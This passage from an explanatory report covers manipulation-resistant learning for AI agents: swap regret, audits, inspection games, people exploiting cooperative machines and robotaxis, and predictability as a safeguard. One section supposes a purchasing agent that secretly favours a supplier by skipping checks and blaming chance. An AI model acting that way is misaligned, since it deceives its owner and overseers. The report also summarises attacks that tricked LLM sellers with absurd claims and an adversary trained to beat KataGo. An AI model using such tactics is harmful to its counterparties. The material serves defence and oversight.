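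The control isn't enough by itself, because memory also helps the weaker agent to bargain better. If the stronger agent steered its opponent while the opponent was improving, the two effects could cancel out. The experimenters should therefore instruct half of the stronger agents to do as well as possible in each deal separately, and the other half to maximize their total over all 40 deals. Here is an invented set of results for the stronger agent's average share of the surplus:

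| Stronger agent's goal | Weaker agent's notes deleted | Weaker agent's notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Each deal separately | 60% | 55% |
| Total over 40 deals | 60% | 65% |

The stronger agent's 60% share in the control reflects its bargaining advantage. Memory raises the weaker agent's share by 5 points when the stronger agent treats each deal separately, but lowers it by 5 points when the stronger agent plans ahead. Planning against an opponent that remembers therefore raises the stronger agent's share by 10 points. If all four shares were about 60%, the stronger agent would simply be better at bargaining.

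The experimenters would first need to check that the weaker agent adapts at all, for example by testing whether it improves over repeated deals with one of the fixed opponents from *TERMS-Bench*. They would also need many separate series, because the 40 deals in a series are not independent observations.

Even a gain of 10 points could come from commitment, because an opponent that keeps notes learns to give in to a stronger agent that never accepts less than a certain price. Shuffling the order of play can again distinguish commitment from steering. The experimenters would save the stronger agent's instructions and notes as they stood before each deal, then run these saved versions in random order against a new copy of the weaker agent.

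## Should deployed agents use manipulation-resistant learning rules?

If such an experiment showed that a stronger agent was steering a weaker one, the weaker agent's developer could give it a different learning rule. Blum and Mansour's method turns any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. In the long run, no optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner using such a rule. But this protection takes many rounds to develop, and it doesn't protect against everything a stronger party can do.

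### One copy for each action

The method runs a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each action. The copy for an action learns only from the rounds in which the learner plays that action, so it can find out whether something else would have done better in those rounds. Hartline sets out the steps of each round:

1. Each copy $a$ recommends a mixed strategy, in which action $b$ has probability $q_a(b)$.
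2. The learner finds probabilities $\alpha$ that satisfy $\alpha(b)=\sum_a \alpha(a)\,q_a(b)$ for every action $b$.
3. It draws its action from $\alpha$.
4. After seeing what every action would have paid, it multiplies these payoffs by $\alpha(a)$ and gives the result to copy $a$.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends A with probability 0.7, and copy B recommends A with probability 0.6. The learner needs $\alpha(A)=0.7\,\alpha(A)+0.6\,(1-\alpha(A))$, so it plays A with probability 2/3. It would also play A with probability 2/3 if it picked copy A with probability 2/3 and copy B with probability 1/3, then followed that copy's recommendation. Such an $\alpha$ is a *stationary distribution*.

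Because of this property, the payoffs credited to the copies add up to exactly what the learner earned. On its share of the rounds, each copy's recommendations are guaranteed to do nearly as well as any single substitute would have. Adding up these guarantees shows that the learner did nearly as well as if it had replaced every action with its best substitute, which is what low swap regret means.

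### The three-action game again

In the three-action game, the optimizer earned 990 by playing Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. Suppose the learner runs a separate copy of its learning rule for each of Left, Mid and Right, and each copy records only the rounds in which the learner played that action. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each copy recommends its own action until another action does equally well on its record.

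| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −5 |
| 506 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 507–1,000 | Bottom | Mid | −988 | 494 |

By round 505, Mid is still far behind in the record for Left, so the learner moves to Right as before. But the record for Right is empty, so a single round of Bottom puts Mid ahead in it, and the learner moves to Mid and stays there. The optimizer's plan now loses 986, about 1 per round, instead of earning about 1 per round.

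Copies that randomize react more slowly. Early in the game, such a learner plays Right part of the time, so the record for Right also includes some losses for Mid, which the learner has to offset after the switch. With a suitable learning rate, this delay grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so in a long enough game the plan still loses about 1 per round.

### What the protection is worth

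In this game, the optimizer's total profit can't exceed twice the learner's swap regret. Suppose the optimizer plays Top with frequency $p$ in the rounds when the learner plays Right. The optimizer then averages $2-4p$ in those rounds, and the learner would have averaged $1-2p$ more by playing Mid instead, which is half the optimizer's profit. The optimizer earns nothing when the learner plays Left or Mid, so the same bound holds for the whole game. The original plan reached this limit, earning 990 when the learner's swap regret was 495.

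No standard weaker than low swap regret protects the learner in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* shows that if a rule has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn $R/2$ more in total than its Stackelberg value allows. That game is a special construction with $2^N$ optimizer actions for $N$ learner actions, so a rule with high swap regret may still be safe in the game where a developer wants to use it.

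Capping the optimizer's payoff doesn't necessarily raise the learner's. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compared rules by what the learner earns when it doesn't know what the optimizer wants. The learner commits to a rule, and the optimizer plays its best plan against that rule. One rule *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible optimizer, and clearly better against at least one. No rule dominates a rule with vanishing swap regret. In large classes of games, however, some other rule dominates multiplicative weights, so a learner using multiplicative weights could switch without doing worse against any optimizer.

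The proof treats a learning rule as a menu from which the optimizer picks its favorite item. Each item specifies how often each pair of actions occurs in the long run. In the three-action game, a mean-based learner's menu includes spending half the game at (Top, Left) and half at (Bottom, Right). A learner with no swap regret doesn't offer this item, because the learner earns more from Mid than from Right when the optimizer plays Bottom. All rules with vanishing swap regret offer the same menu, and every other no-regret rule offers that menu plus extra items.

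Some extra items benefit the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mention settings involving contracts in which both sides gain when the learner is manipulable. A small change to the three-action game has the same effect. In the changed game, the learner gets 0.2 instead of 0 at (Bottom, Right), and the optimizer loses 4 instead of 2 at (Top, Right). The optimizer would now lose too much by committing to a mixture that makes Right acceptable to the learner, so its Stackelberg value is 0, which it gets when the learner plays Left.

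| Learner in the changed game, 1,000 rounds | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Best total so far, steered by half Top and half Bottom | 990 | 99 |
| No swap regret, facing a Stackelberg strategy | 0 | at most 10 |

Here the learner earns about ten times as much by being manipulable. A learner that expected such an optimizer could start with the menu of a no-swap-regret rule and add this one item. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that infinitely many rules are undominated, many of which add items in this way. A no-swap-regret rule is therefore a sensible default for a learner that knows little about the other side, but a learner that knows more can sometimes do better with a different rule.

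### How long the learner has to wait

Hartline bounds the swap regret per round over $T$ rounds by $2kh\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ when the copies use multiplicative weights, where $k$ is the number of actions and $h$ is the range of the payoffs. In the three-action game, the learner's payoffs run from −1 to 1, so $h$ is 2. The limit on the optimizer's profit is twice the bound on swap regret.

| Rounds | Bound on swap regret per round | Limit on the optimizer's profit per round |
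|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The optimizer can never earn more than 2 per round in this game, so the guarantee is still meaningless after 100 rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and the learner may do better in practice. But the guarantee can take much longer to become meaningful in other games, such as Hartline's earlier example in which the optimizer gains 100 times what the learner loses.

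Slower learning also reduces the learner's earnings when nobody is trying to steer it. In the experiments of *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), players who switched from a no-regret rule to Blum and Mansour's method usually earned less, while their opponents earned more. The cause was the learning rate. Each copy of the original rule receives only its share of every payoff, so with the same nominal rate and $N$ actions, the combined rule learns up to $N$ times more slowly. Multiplying the rate by $N$ gave promising results. The opponents played at random or used learning rules of their own, so the experiments did not measure how much the method helps against an opponent that plans how to steer the learner.

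### Private information and several stages

In many real interactions, the learner has information the optimizer lacks, such as how much a buyer values an item today. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* shows that an optimizer can still beat its Stackelberg value against a learner that runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each private situation. The learner's action in each situation may be a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner used that action. But those averages cover different rounds for different situations, so the learner's behaviour as a whole need not be a best response to any single commitment.

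One remedy is to treat every complete plan, which assigns an action to each situation, as a single action. With three actions and ten situations, there are 59,049 plans. At the guaranteed rate, the learner would need about 65 million rounds to bring its regret per round below 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more practical standard, profile swap regret, which depends only on the average pattern of joint play. The analyst splits this pattern into pieces, each pairing a learner strategy with an optimizer strategy, and adds up how much the learner would have gained by best responding in each piece. Profile swap regret is the smallest total across all such splits. A rule is safe from manipulation exactly when this regret goes to zero, including in games with several stages,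 such as bargaining. A learner can keep it low with an efficient algorithm. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) contrasts this with full swap regret, which counts every possible substitution and is intractable to minimize in multi-stage games.

The learner can use this standard only if it observes the optimizer's actions. If it sees only the payoff each of its own options would have given, it needs a stricter form of regret, for which no efficient method is known.

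Bidders in repeated auctions can protect themselves from manipulation more easily. Earlier work showed that online gradient descent is enough if the bidder describes its strategy in terms of the quantiles of its values. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) extends this to a broad class of learning rules. The result relies on the structure of auctions, but learning agents are already common there.

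### When an optimizer faces two protected learners

An optimizer may be able to manipulate several learners together even if each has vanishing swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners that use Blum and Mansour's method. The optimizer and both learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 whenever the learners choose differently from each other.

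The learners see the same history and use the same rule, so they always have the same mixed strategy, though they draw their actions independently. If each plays 1 with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. An optimizer that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps the history balanced, so $p$ stays near one half and the optimizer earns almost 0.5 per round. If it flips a fair coin every round instead, one action comes up more often by chance, the learners lean towards it, and they disagree less often. Any other fixed mixture earns the optimizer even less.

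The effect is small in this example. The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, and a rough calculation gives an actual advantage of about 0.015. The learners also lose almost nothing, because they match the optimizer about half of the time either way. The example proves that protecting each learner individually doesn't guarantee joint protection, but it doesn't show that the learners lose much as a result.

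Collina and colleagues also give a remedy, in which every learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game each round and plays its own part in it. The learners keep their real payoffs in this game, but an imaginary player replaces the optimizer. The imaginary player's payoff depends on how far actual play has strayed from the learners' target, a mixture of outcomes in which they best respond to each other and to a fixed optimizer strategy. Playing the equilibrium keeps this gap to at most $\sqrt{2/T}$ after $T$ rounds, or about 0.014 after 10,000. With a further adjustment to the algorithm, the optimizer can do no better in the long run than by repeating one mixed strategy.

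Computing a Nash equilibrium every round is impractical in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this difficulty. They construct a game in which the optimizer profits whenever a learner could gain by changing its action, so the learners can protect themselves only by playing close to a Nash equilibrium. An efficient method for protecting all the learners together would therefore also find equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

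The learners must also know each other's payoffs. Competing sellers may not have that information, and competition law may restrict sharing it. If one learner abandons the agreement, the others can still protect themselves individually. Each compares its results with what it would expect if everyone complied, and switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's method if the difference grows too large. To make this comparison, each learner has to choose at random in some rounds, about 10% of them in a 10,000-round game.

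### What the cap leaves to the stronger party

A learner with no swap regret still best responds to commitments. In Conitzer's game, it gets about 0.5 per round when the row player commits, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

The stronger party can commit without writing a planning algorithm. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) studies people who each have a no-regret agent playing for them. Each owner tells their agent the payoffs, and may gain by lying to it. In one example, two firms with equal costs let their agents choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The table scales the profits so that each firm earns 100 when both owners tell the truth.

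| Costs the owners report (true cost 0.5) | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| First reports 0.375, second reports 0.5 | 112.5 | 56 |
| Both report 0.4 | 72 | 72 |

The agent that was told its costs are low produces more, and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. The lie therefore works like a commitment to high output. The honest firm loses almost half its profit even though its agent responds correctly, and a more manipulation-resistant learning rule wouldn't change the result. But if both owners lie as much as is worthwhile, both earn less than if they had told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that an owner has a reason to misreport when its player has an action that is always best but would gain by committing to a different one.

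Resisting manipulation doesn't make a learner cooperate either. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner with no regret over single actions keeps defecting whatever the optimizer does. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* shows that no learner, whether or not it resists exploitation, can reliably learn to cooperate with anyone willing to.

The earlier example of this problem involved partners who never forgive a wrong first move, but the main theorem covers more forgiving ones. Against these partners, a learner that settles on one action for good eventually gets the same average payoff as if it had played that action from the start, whatever happened before. Even so, for any learning rule there is such a partner against which the learner does worse than it would have with the best single action. In a game where two players earn 1 if they choose the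 same one of ten actions and 0 otherwise, the shortfall can be at least about 0.32 per round.

Such a partner keeps increasing the time it needs to respond, so the learner never finds out an action's long-run reward. A partner that is an ordinary learner can behave similarly. Suppose it best responds to the learner's whole history, and the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds. To try another, equally good action, the learner may have to play it for more than 1,000 rounds before the partner follows. Learning becomes possible again if the partner settles within a fixed time whatever the history. The paper also suggests assuming that the partner adapts rationally towards the shared goal, a condition that may be easier to satisfy.

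### Fitting the rule to a language-model agent

Blum and Mansour's method needs a short list of actions, a payoff for each and many rounds. But a language-model agent can write anything and may deal with the same party only a few times.

A developer could put a program around the model to supply the list. For each deal, the program would choose one of, say, five negotiating strategies, the model would carry it out, and the program would record the result. Treating conduct over a whole deal as one action can take account of how the other side responds within the deal. But the program would see only the payoff of the strategy it used. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a bound that Hartline quotes for this situation guarantees external regret below 0.05 per deal only after about 22,000 deals, and low swap regret is harder still. The program also wouldn't stop an opponent from deceiving the model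 within a deal.

A company that closes 1,000 deals a day with the same platform could reach that number in about three weeks by pooling its agents' experience. But if all its agents share one set of records, the platform can influence them all by steering some of them.

Training would build the protection into the model itself, but Park and Ozdaglar's swap-regret objective has so far produced suitable rules only in a greatly simplified language model.

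An outside audit requires no change to the agent. An owner auditing its own agent knows the payoffs, so it can easily calculate swap regret if the log records what the alternatives would have yielded.

Hartline describes a similar audit for regulators who want to detect collusion between pricing algorithms. The regulator estimates each seller's swap regret from its prices and sales, without seeing any source code. Any seller can comply, since efficient learning rules with vanishing swap regret exist. The audit could also detect the high-price strategy that hurt buyers in the earlier pricing game. The learner in that game had no regret, but the optimizer's regret was about 0.6 per round, because it earned about 0.37 and could have earned nearly 1 by always slightly undercutting the learner. A regulator can't tell from regret alone whether such a seller is keeping prices high on purpose or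 doesn't know a better strategy, but the seller isn't competing in either case.

But the regulator needs a lot of data. With ten price levels and a maximum price of 1, a target regret of 0.05, and a seller that tries every price at least 5% of the time, the known guarantee requires about 16 million rounds, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and an unstated constant. The regulator also has to guess the seller's costs, and a colluding seller can pass if its prices would be competitive for a firm with higher costs. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) adds a second condition, that the seller must not do better than its best single price would have done. A seller that does better must have had useful information about what its rival would charge.

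Negotiations are harder to audit because they involve private information and several stages. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that calculating profile swap regret from a log is NP-hard, even though a learner can efficiently keep it low. An auditor could instead check *linear swap regret*, a weaker measure that allows only linear substitutions. A high value shows that the agent's learning rule can be manipulated, but a low value doesn't rule this out.

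### Alarms, limits and people

A learner could also use an alarm that detects the sudden change of play that steering relies on. Suppose the original learner in the three-action game erases its totals the first time it sees Bottom 20 times in a row. The optimizer's plan then loses about 930 instead of earning 990. But an optimizer that knows about the alarm can avoid triggering it by playing Top once after every 19 rounds of Bottom, and the plan still earns 890. This doesn't work against a learner using Blum and Mansour's method, because 19 rounds of Bottom for every round of Top still put Mid far ahead on its record for Right. Alarms are useful mainly against optimizers that don't know about them, and they can also go off when an honest partner's circumstances change.

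Another option is to limit how much the agent adapts. If it carries nothing over from one deal to the next, nobody can steer its learning between deals, but it also can't correct its own mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, kept accepting the claim that scissors beat rock. A milder limit is a floor based on the payoff the agent can guarantee itself. If its average payoff falls clearly below that level, it switches to the strategy that guarantees it. ShapeLLM's opponent in the prisoner's dilemma would soon have switched, since it ended up with 0.10 per round when defecting guaranteed it 1. A floor doesn't help the buyer whose guarantee is 0, or any agent whose payoff stays above its guarantee despite its losses.

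The agent can also hand the deal over to a person, who can refuse an unfair offer or find another partner. This is too expensive for small deals, and people don't reliably notice when they are losing, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal showed. The agent should therefore base the handover on the size of the deal or on a calculated signal, such as high regret or a payoff below the floor.

### Which rule fits where

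| Situation | Suitable rule | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game, or only two actions for the learner | An ordinary no-regret rule | Early losses while it learns |
| Thousands of rounds, a few actions, one stronger party with unknown aims | Blum and Mansour's method, with a raised learning rate | Commitment by the stronger party |
| Repeated auctions | A no-regret rule adapted to auctions | Values or goals that don't fit the model |
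| Private information or several stages, over a long period | A rule with low profile swap regret | Logs that are hard to audit |
| Several learners facing one platform | Individual protection, with joint protection only in small games | Joint manipulation |
| A partner that may reciprocate | A reciprocating policy with a floor | Cooperation on poor terms |
| A few deals with open-ended conversation | Fixed limits, little carried over between deals, and a person for large stakes | Mistakes within a deal |

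The case for manipulation-resistant rules is strongest for automated bidding and pricing agents, because they choose among a limited number of actions, play many rounds and often face a platform that knows far more than they do. Several popular no-regret rules are mean-based, and Deng and colleagues showed that one steering plan can work against all mean-based learners, so a platform could use the same plan against many of its customers. For language-model agents that negotiate occasionally, the losses measured so far came from weaknesses within single deals, which a new learning rule wouldn't fix.

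Whether a deployed agent should use a resistant rule depends on how likely it is to meet a planner. Suppose a resistant rule lowers a buyer's payoff by 0.01 per round because it learns more slowly, and a seller who steers an ordinary rule takes the 0.5 per round that the buyer would otherwise keep. If the resistant rule prevents that loss, it is worth using when more than 2% of sellers steer. In the original three-action game, steering did not lower the learner's payoff compared with the even Stackelberg mixture, so even a small slowdown could outweigh the benefit of protection to the learner.

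## Predictability as a safeguard and as a weakness

The Blum-Mansour method and multiplicative weights are both published algorithms, but an optimizer facing a single learner can manipulate only multiplicative weights. An agent's rule can therefore be fully predictable without being manipulable.

Developers, owners and regulators all have good reasons to want predictable agents. Developers need an agent to behave after testing much as it did in tests, owners want to know what it will do with their money, and regulators can enforce a rule only if they can tell whether an agent follows it. But a counterparty can use the same knowledge to plan against the agent. Much of this conflict goes away once we distinguish agents that commit from agents that adapt, predictable limits from predictable individual moves, and what overseers know from what counterparties know.

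### A published random policy

Suppose a company's purchasing agent handles invoices from one supplier, who can bill each one honestly or pad it by $10. Checking an invoice costs the company $2 and always reveals padding. If the agent finds padding, the company pays only the correct amount and the supplier loses $30 in penalties. Unchecked padding costs the company $10.

If the agent follows a fixed schedule that the supplier knows, the supplier pads every invoice the agent won't check. Checking a fraction $f$ of the invoices then costs the company $2f+10(1-f)=10-8f$ dollars per invoice, so the best fixed schedule is to check every invoice, which costs \$2 per invoice.

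If the agent now checks each invoice at random with probability $q$, padding earns the supplier $10(1-q)-30q=10-40q$ on average, so padding loses money once $q$ exceeds 25%. The agent can announce that it checks 26% of invoices, and the company's cost falls to $0.52.

| Agent's policy | Supplier's best reply | Company's cost per invoice | Supplier's gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every fourth invoice | Pad the other three | $8.00 | $7.50 |
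| Check every invoice | Bill honestly | $2.00 | $0 |
| No commitment (Nash equilibrium) | Pad 20% at random | $2.00 | $0 |
| Announce random checks of 26% | Bill honestly | $0.52 | $0 |
| Follow the best total so far | Build trust, then pad | $2.00 | $2.00 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the agent checks 25% of invoices, almost as many as under the announced policy, but the company pays about four times as much because the supplier keeps padding them. The announcement has to be binding, since an agent facing an honest supplier could save money by not checking at all.

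The agent in the last row of the table adapts. It starts by not checking, then picks whichever option would have cost less in total so far. After 800 honest invoices, not checking is ahead by $1,600. Each padded invoice reduces that lead by $8, so the supplier can pad the next 200 unchecked. The company loses $2,000 to the supplier, but the agent has no external regret because checking every invoice would have cost the same.

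The supplier's $2 per invoice is also its own Stackelberg value, which it could approach by committing to pad slightly less than 20% of invoices at random. By adapting, the agent gave the supplier the advantage of committing first. The supplier can predict the adaptive agent and the committed agent equally well, but only the committed agent benefits from being predictable.

Under the announced policy, the supplier knows the probability of a check but not which invoices the agent will check. If the supplier could predict the agent's random numbers, it would face a fixed schedule again. The company also has to estimate the supplier's incentives. If padding could add $15 instead of $10, a 26% chance of a check would no longer deter the supplier, and the company would lose about $11.60 per invoice. A wide margin is worth the cost here, because checking 40% of invoices would deter the supplier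 in both cases and cost only $0.80 per invoice.

### When fast adaptation gives away the lead

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested at the University of Washington how an AI's speed of adaptation affects who leads. Participants recruited online moved a cursor and tried to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size showed their cost, which depended on both the cursor's position and a hidden action by the AI. The AI had its own cost, and at each time step it used gradient descent to change its action by

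$$-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,c_M(h,m),$$

where $h$ is the person's action, $m$ the AI's action, $c_M$ the AI's cost and $\alpha$ its adaptation rate. The five rates ran from 0, where the AI stayed at its Nash action, to 1, where it jumped straight to its best response. Thirty people played each version of the game, with four 25-second trials at each rate in random order.

In the main version, the person's action had two coordinates, both −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and both +0.25 at the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader. The median person ended near the Nash equilibrium when the AI's rate was 0.001, about halfway between the two at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg outcome at 0.1. Under the game's cost formulas, this shift lowers the person's cost from about 0.20 to about −0.06.

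The participants didn't need to plan or know anything about the AI's rule to take the lead. When the AI adapts slowly, its action hardly changes while the person tries different positions, so the person finds the best reply to a nearly fixed action. When the AI adapts quickly, the circle's size already reflects the AI's response to each position, so the person can settle where the circle is smallest, the position a Stackelberg leader would choose.

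The AI lost nothing by this, but only because of how the researchers built the game. The two outcomes have the same actions with opposite signs, and the AI's cost formula gives the same value when every action changes sign, so its cost is about 0.91 at both. In other games, a fast follower can lose a lot.

Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots that showed how well they would do at nearby positions if the AI kept its current action. They ended closer to the Nash equilibrium. The grid is accurate only if the AI doesn't respond, so it probably encouraged people to treat the AI's action as fixed. So what the interface shows, as well as the AI's rule, can affect whether a person takes the lead.

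Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had already found the same effect of speed with 20 people and seven rates. Their further experiment, with 20 other people, showed that a machine can also take the lead by adapting in a different way. Within each trial, the machine's action was a fixed multiple of the person's. The machine tried two slightly different multiples in successive trials, compared its own costs and moved towards the better one. After nine such updates, the outcome was close to the machine's optimum, at the person's expense, although people still responded optimally to each multiple.

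In another version, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose its best rule given that estimate. People gained and the machine lost, so an accurate model of people's responses was not enough for the machine to take the lead. The machine gained only when it tried different rules and adjusted according to how well each worked once people had responded.

Slowing an agent's learning isn't a general defence either, because slow updates helped M-FOS exploit naive learners. A fast learner gives up the lead to a party that commits to a strategy, but a slow one reacts too late when the other party keeps changing its play.

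### Machines that cooperate whatever happens

People take advantage of cooperative machines even without practice. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them. They cooperated less only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared those American results with a new sample from Japan. In one of the games, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The table shows how often second players reciprocated and what a first player who always trusted would earn on average at those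 rates.

| | Second players who reciprocated | First player's average from trusting |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, human first player** | 75% | 52.5 |
| **United States, AI first player** | 34% | 23.8 |
| **Japan, human first player** | 66% | 46.2 |
| **Japan, AI first player** | 56% | 39.2 |

Distrust can't explain the American gap, because second players knew that the AI had already trusted them. An AI that always trusted Americans would earn less than the safe 30 points. In Japan, the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant, and Japanese players who exploited an AI reported much more guilt than Americans did (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). So how much a cooperative agent loses depends on where its owner deploys it. Each person played only once, so the experiment measures willingness to exploit an AI, not whether people learn to do it better.

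*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on cooperation between people and language-model agents, with 1,152 participants. People played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner of the same type in each round, and exchanged messages before every choice. Agents designed to be helpful cooperated almost every time, but people cooperated less with them than with other people. Agents designed to balance their own interest with the common interest sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and people cooperated with them about as much as with other people.

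The study can't isolate the effect of the broken promises, because the two kinds of agent also wrote different messages and people reached agreements more often with the balanced ones. It is therefore weak grounds for concluding that agents should break promises. Tit-for-tat is at least as predictable as unconditional cooperation, and it gives a regular partner a reason to cooperate. An agent that meets each stranger only once can't reciprocate in this way unless those strangers know its record with others.

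### Cars that always give way

Self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people drove a simulated car towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer had the right of way. People earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If a person drove onto the bridge out of turn, the self-driving car backed off to avoid a collision.

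About 85% of participants forced the car back at least once in 20 crossings. For 18 of the 55 participants, the car always gave way. For the others, it punished being forced back by taking the bridge first on the next crossing and blocking it for 18 seconds, which limited the person's earnings to about 2 cents. It returned to normal driving once the person respected the right of way.

Both cars were predictable, but only the punishing car had a fixed response that made aggression unprofitable. Among people who forced the car back at least once, all 16 who faced the submissive car did it again, compared with 17 of 31 who faced the punishing car (p = 0.0016). The punishing car also sounded its horn, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. The punishment depended on people learning the car's rule, which was simple enough to learn after one offence.

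Soni and Fox (2026) tested a random policy on a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, each repeatedly chooses to go slow or fast. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, but is never certain to, so the pedestrian always faces some risk in pushing ahead. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle in 43%.

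The study didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so it doesn't show how much the randomness helped. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could stop it. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Although the vehicle's choices were random, the pedestrians could exploit their knowledge that the passenger would stop it.

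Anecdotes about Waymo's robotaxis suggest that this also happens outside experiments. A driver in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* says she goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who trapped three passengers for six minutes while he punched the windows. The car did not move while he stood close to it, and drove off once he stepped far enough away.

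Waymo has made its cars more assertive, explaining that cars that drive too passively can disrupt traffic, according to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). But the cars' caution has also been valuable. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A car can become less predictable about when it waits or merges and still keep its limit on endangering people.

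### Weaknesses that people don't share

Programs can find weaknesses in other programs that a human tester would miss. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Researchers used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent specifically to beat it, and the opponent won 97% of their games. KataGo is a difficult target because Go is zero-sum and KataGo's developers designed it to withstand opponents. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder but did not stop it. The same attack worked on two other Go programs, so keeping a program's code secret may not protect it if attackers can practise on a similar one.

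Language-model agents can have equally unfamiliar weaknesses. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft had agents bargain over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer. They had a model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on all kinds of subjects, into about 12 bargaining strategies for the buyer. One strategy, based on an article about neural networks, was to claim that the buyer's payment software was mathematically unable to offer more than $3 per bean.

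When GPT-5 bargained with itself for 1,000 rounds without these strategies, the seller never accepted less than $4. Against buyers with the strategies, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When buyers used familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, the models held their price or made a counter-offer without conceding.

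Huang and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to resist the tactics that work on people, which leaves them less prepared for claims that a person would dismiss at once. This is plausible, but they give no loss rate for familiar tactics to compare with these figures, and they did not test the odd tactics on people. An average over 30,000 strategies probably understates the danger, though, because a real attacker would find the few that work and keep using them.

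A developer who tests an agent only against familiar tactics may think they can predict its behaviour, but a counterparty who has searched more widely can predict it better. Overseers therefore need to search at least as widely as attackers do. They can also set limits that don't depend on recognizing the attack. Huang and colleagues define a seller's loss as a sale below $4. A simple program that blocked such sales would have prevented all of the sellers' losses, however strange the buyer's argument, though a buyer could still have talked the seller down to $4.01.

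### Randomness within declared limits

Unpredictable agents are harder to oversee. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Randomness can also hide misconduct. A purchasing agent that favoured one supplier could skip checks on that supplier's invoices and say each omission was due to chance.

The overseer can deal with the first problem by letting the agent choose at random only among moves the overseer has already approved. In the inspection game, for example, the agent can only check an invoice or pay it, and either move is acceptable for any invoice.

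Records help with the second problem. At a rate of 26%, an agent should check about 260 of 1,000 invoices, and chance alone would produce fewer than 230 checks less than 2% of the time. The overseer can compare the rates for different suppliers to catch favouritism. Better still, it can take the random numbers from a generator that the agent doesn't control, then replay every decision from the log. This also makes the announced policy binding, because the agent can't stop checking without the overseer noticing. The supplier can see the numbers only after the checks are over.

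An agent can safely disclose some limits, such as never shipping goods before payment, but others should be known only to the agent, its owner and its overseer. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers who revealed their budget paid more than the retail price. Secrecy works best for information that changes from deal to deal, such as the top price or the next random number. A learning rule that stays the same for years is harder to hide, because counterparties can observe it or practise on the same model. Developers should therefore choose a rule that is safe even if everyone knows it, such as one with no swap regret when the agent has a few actions and plays many rounds.

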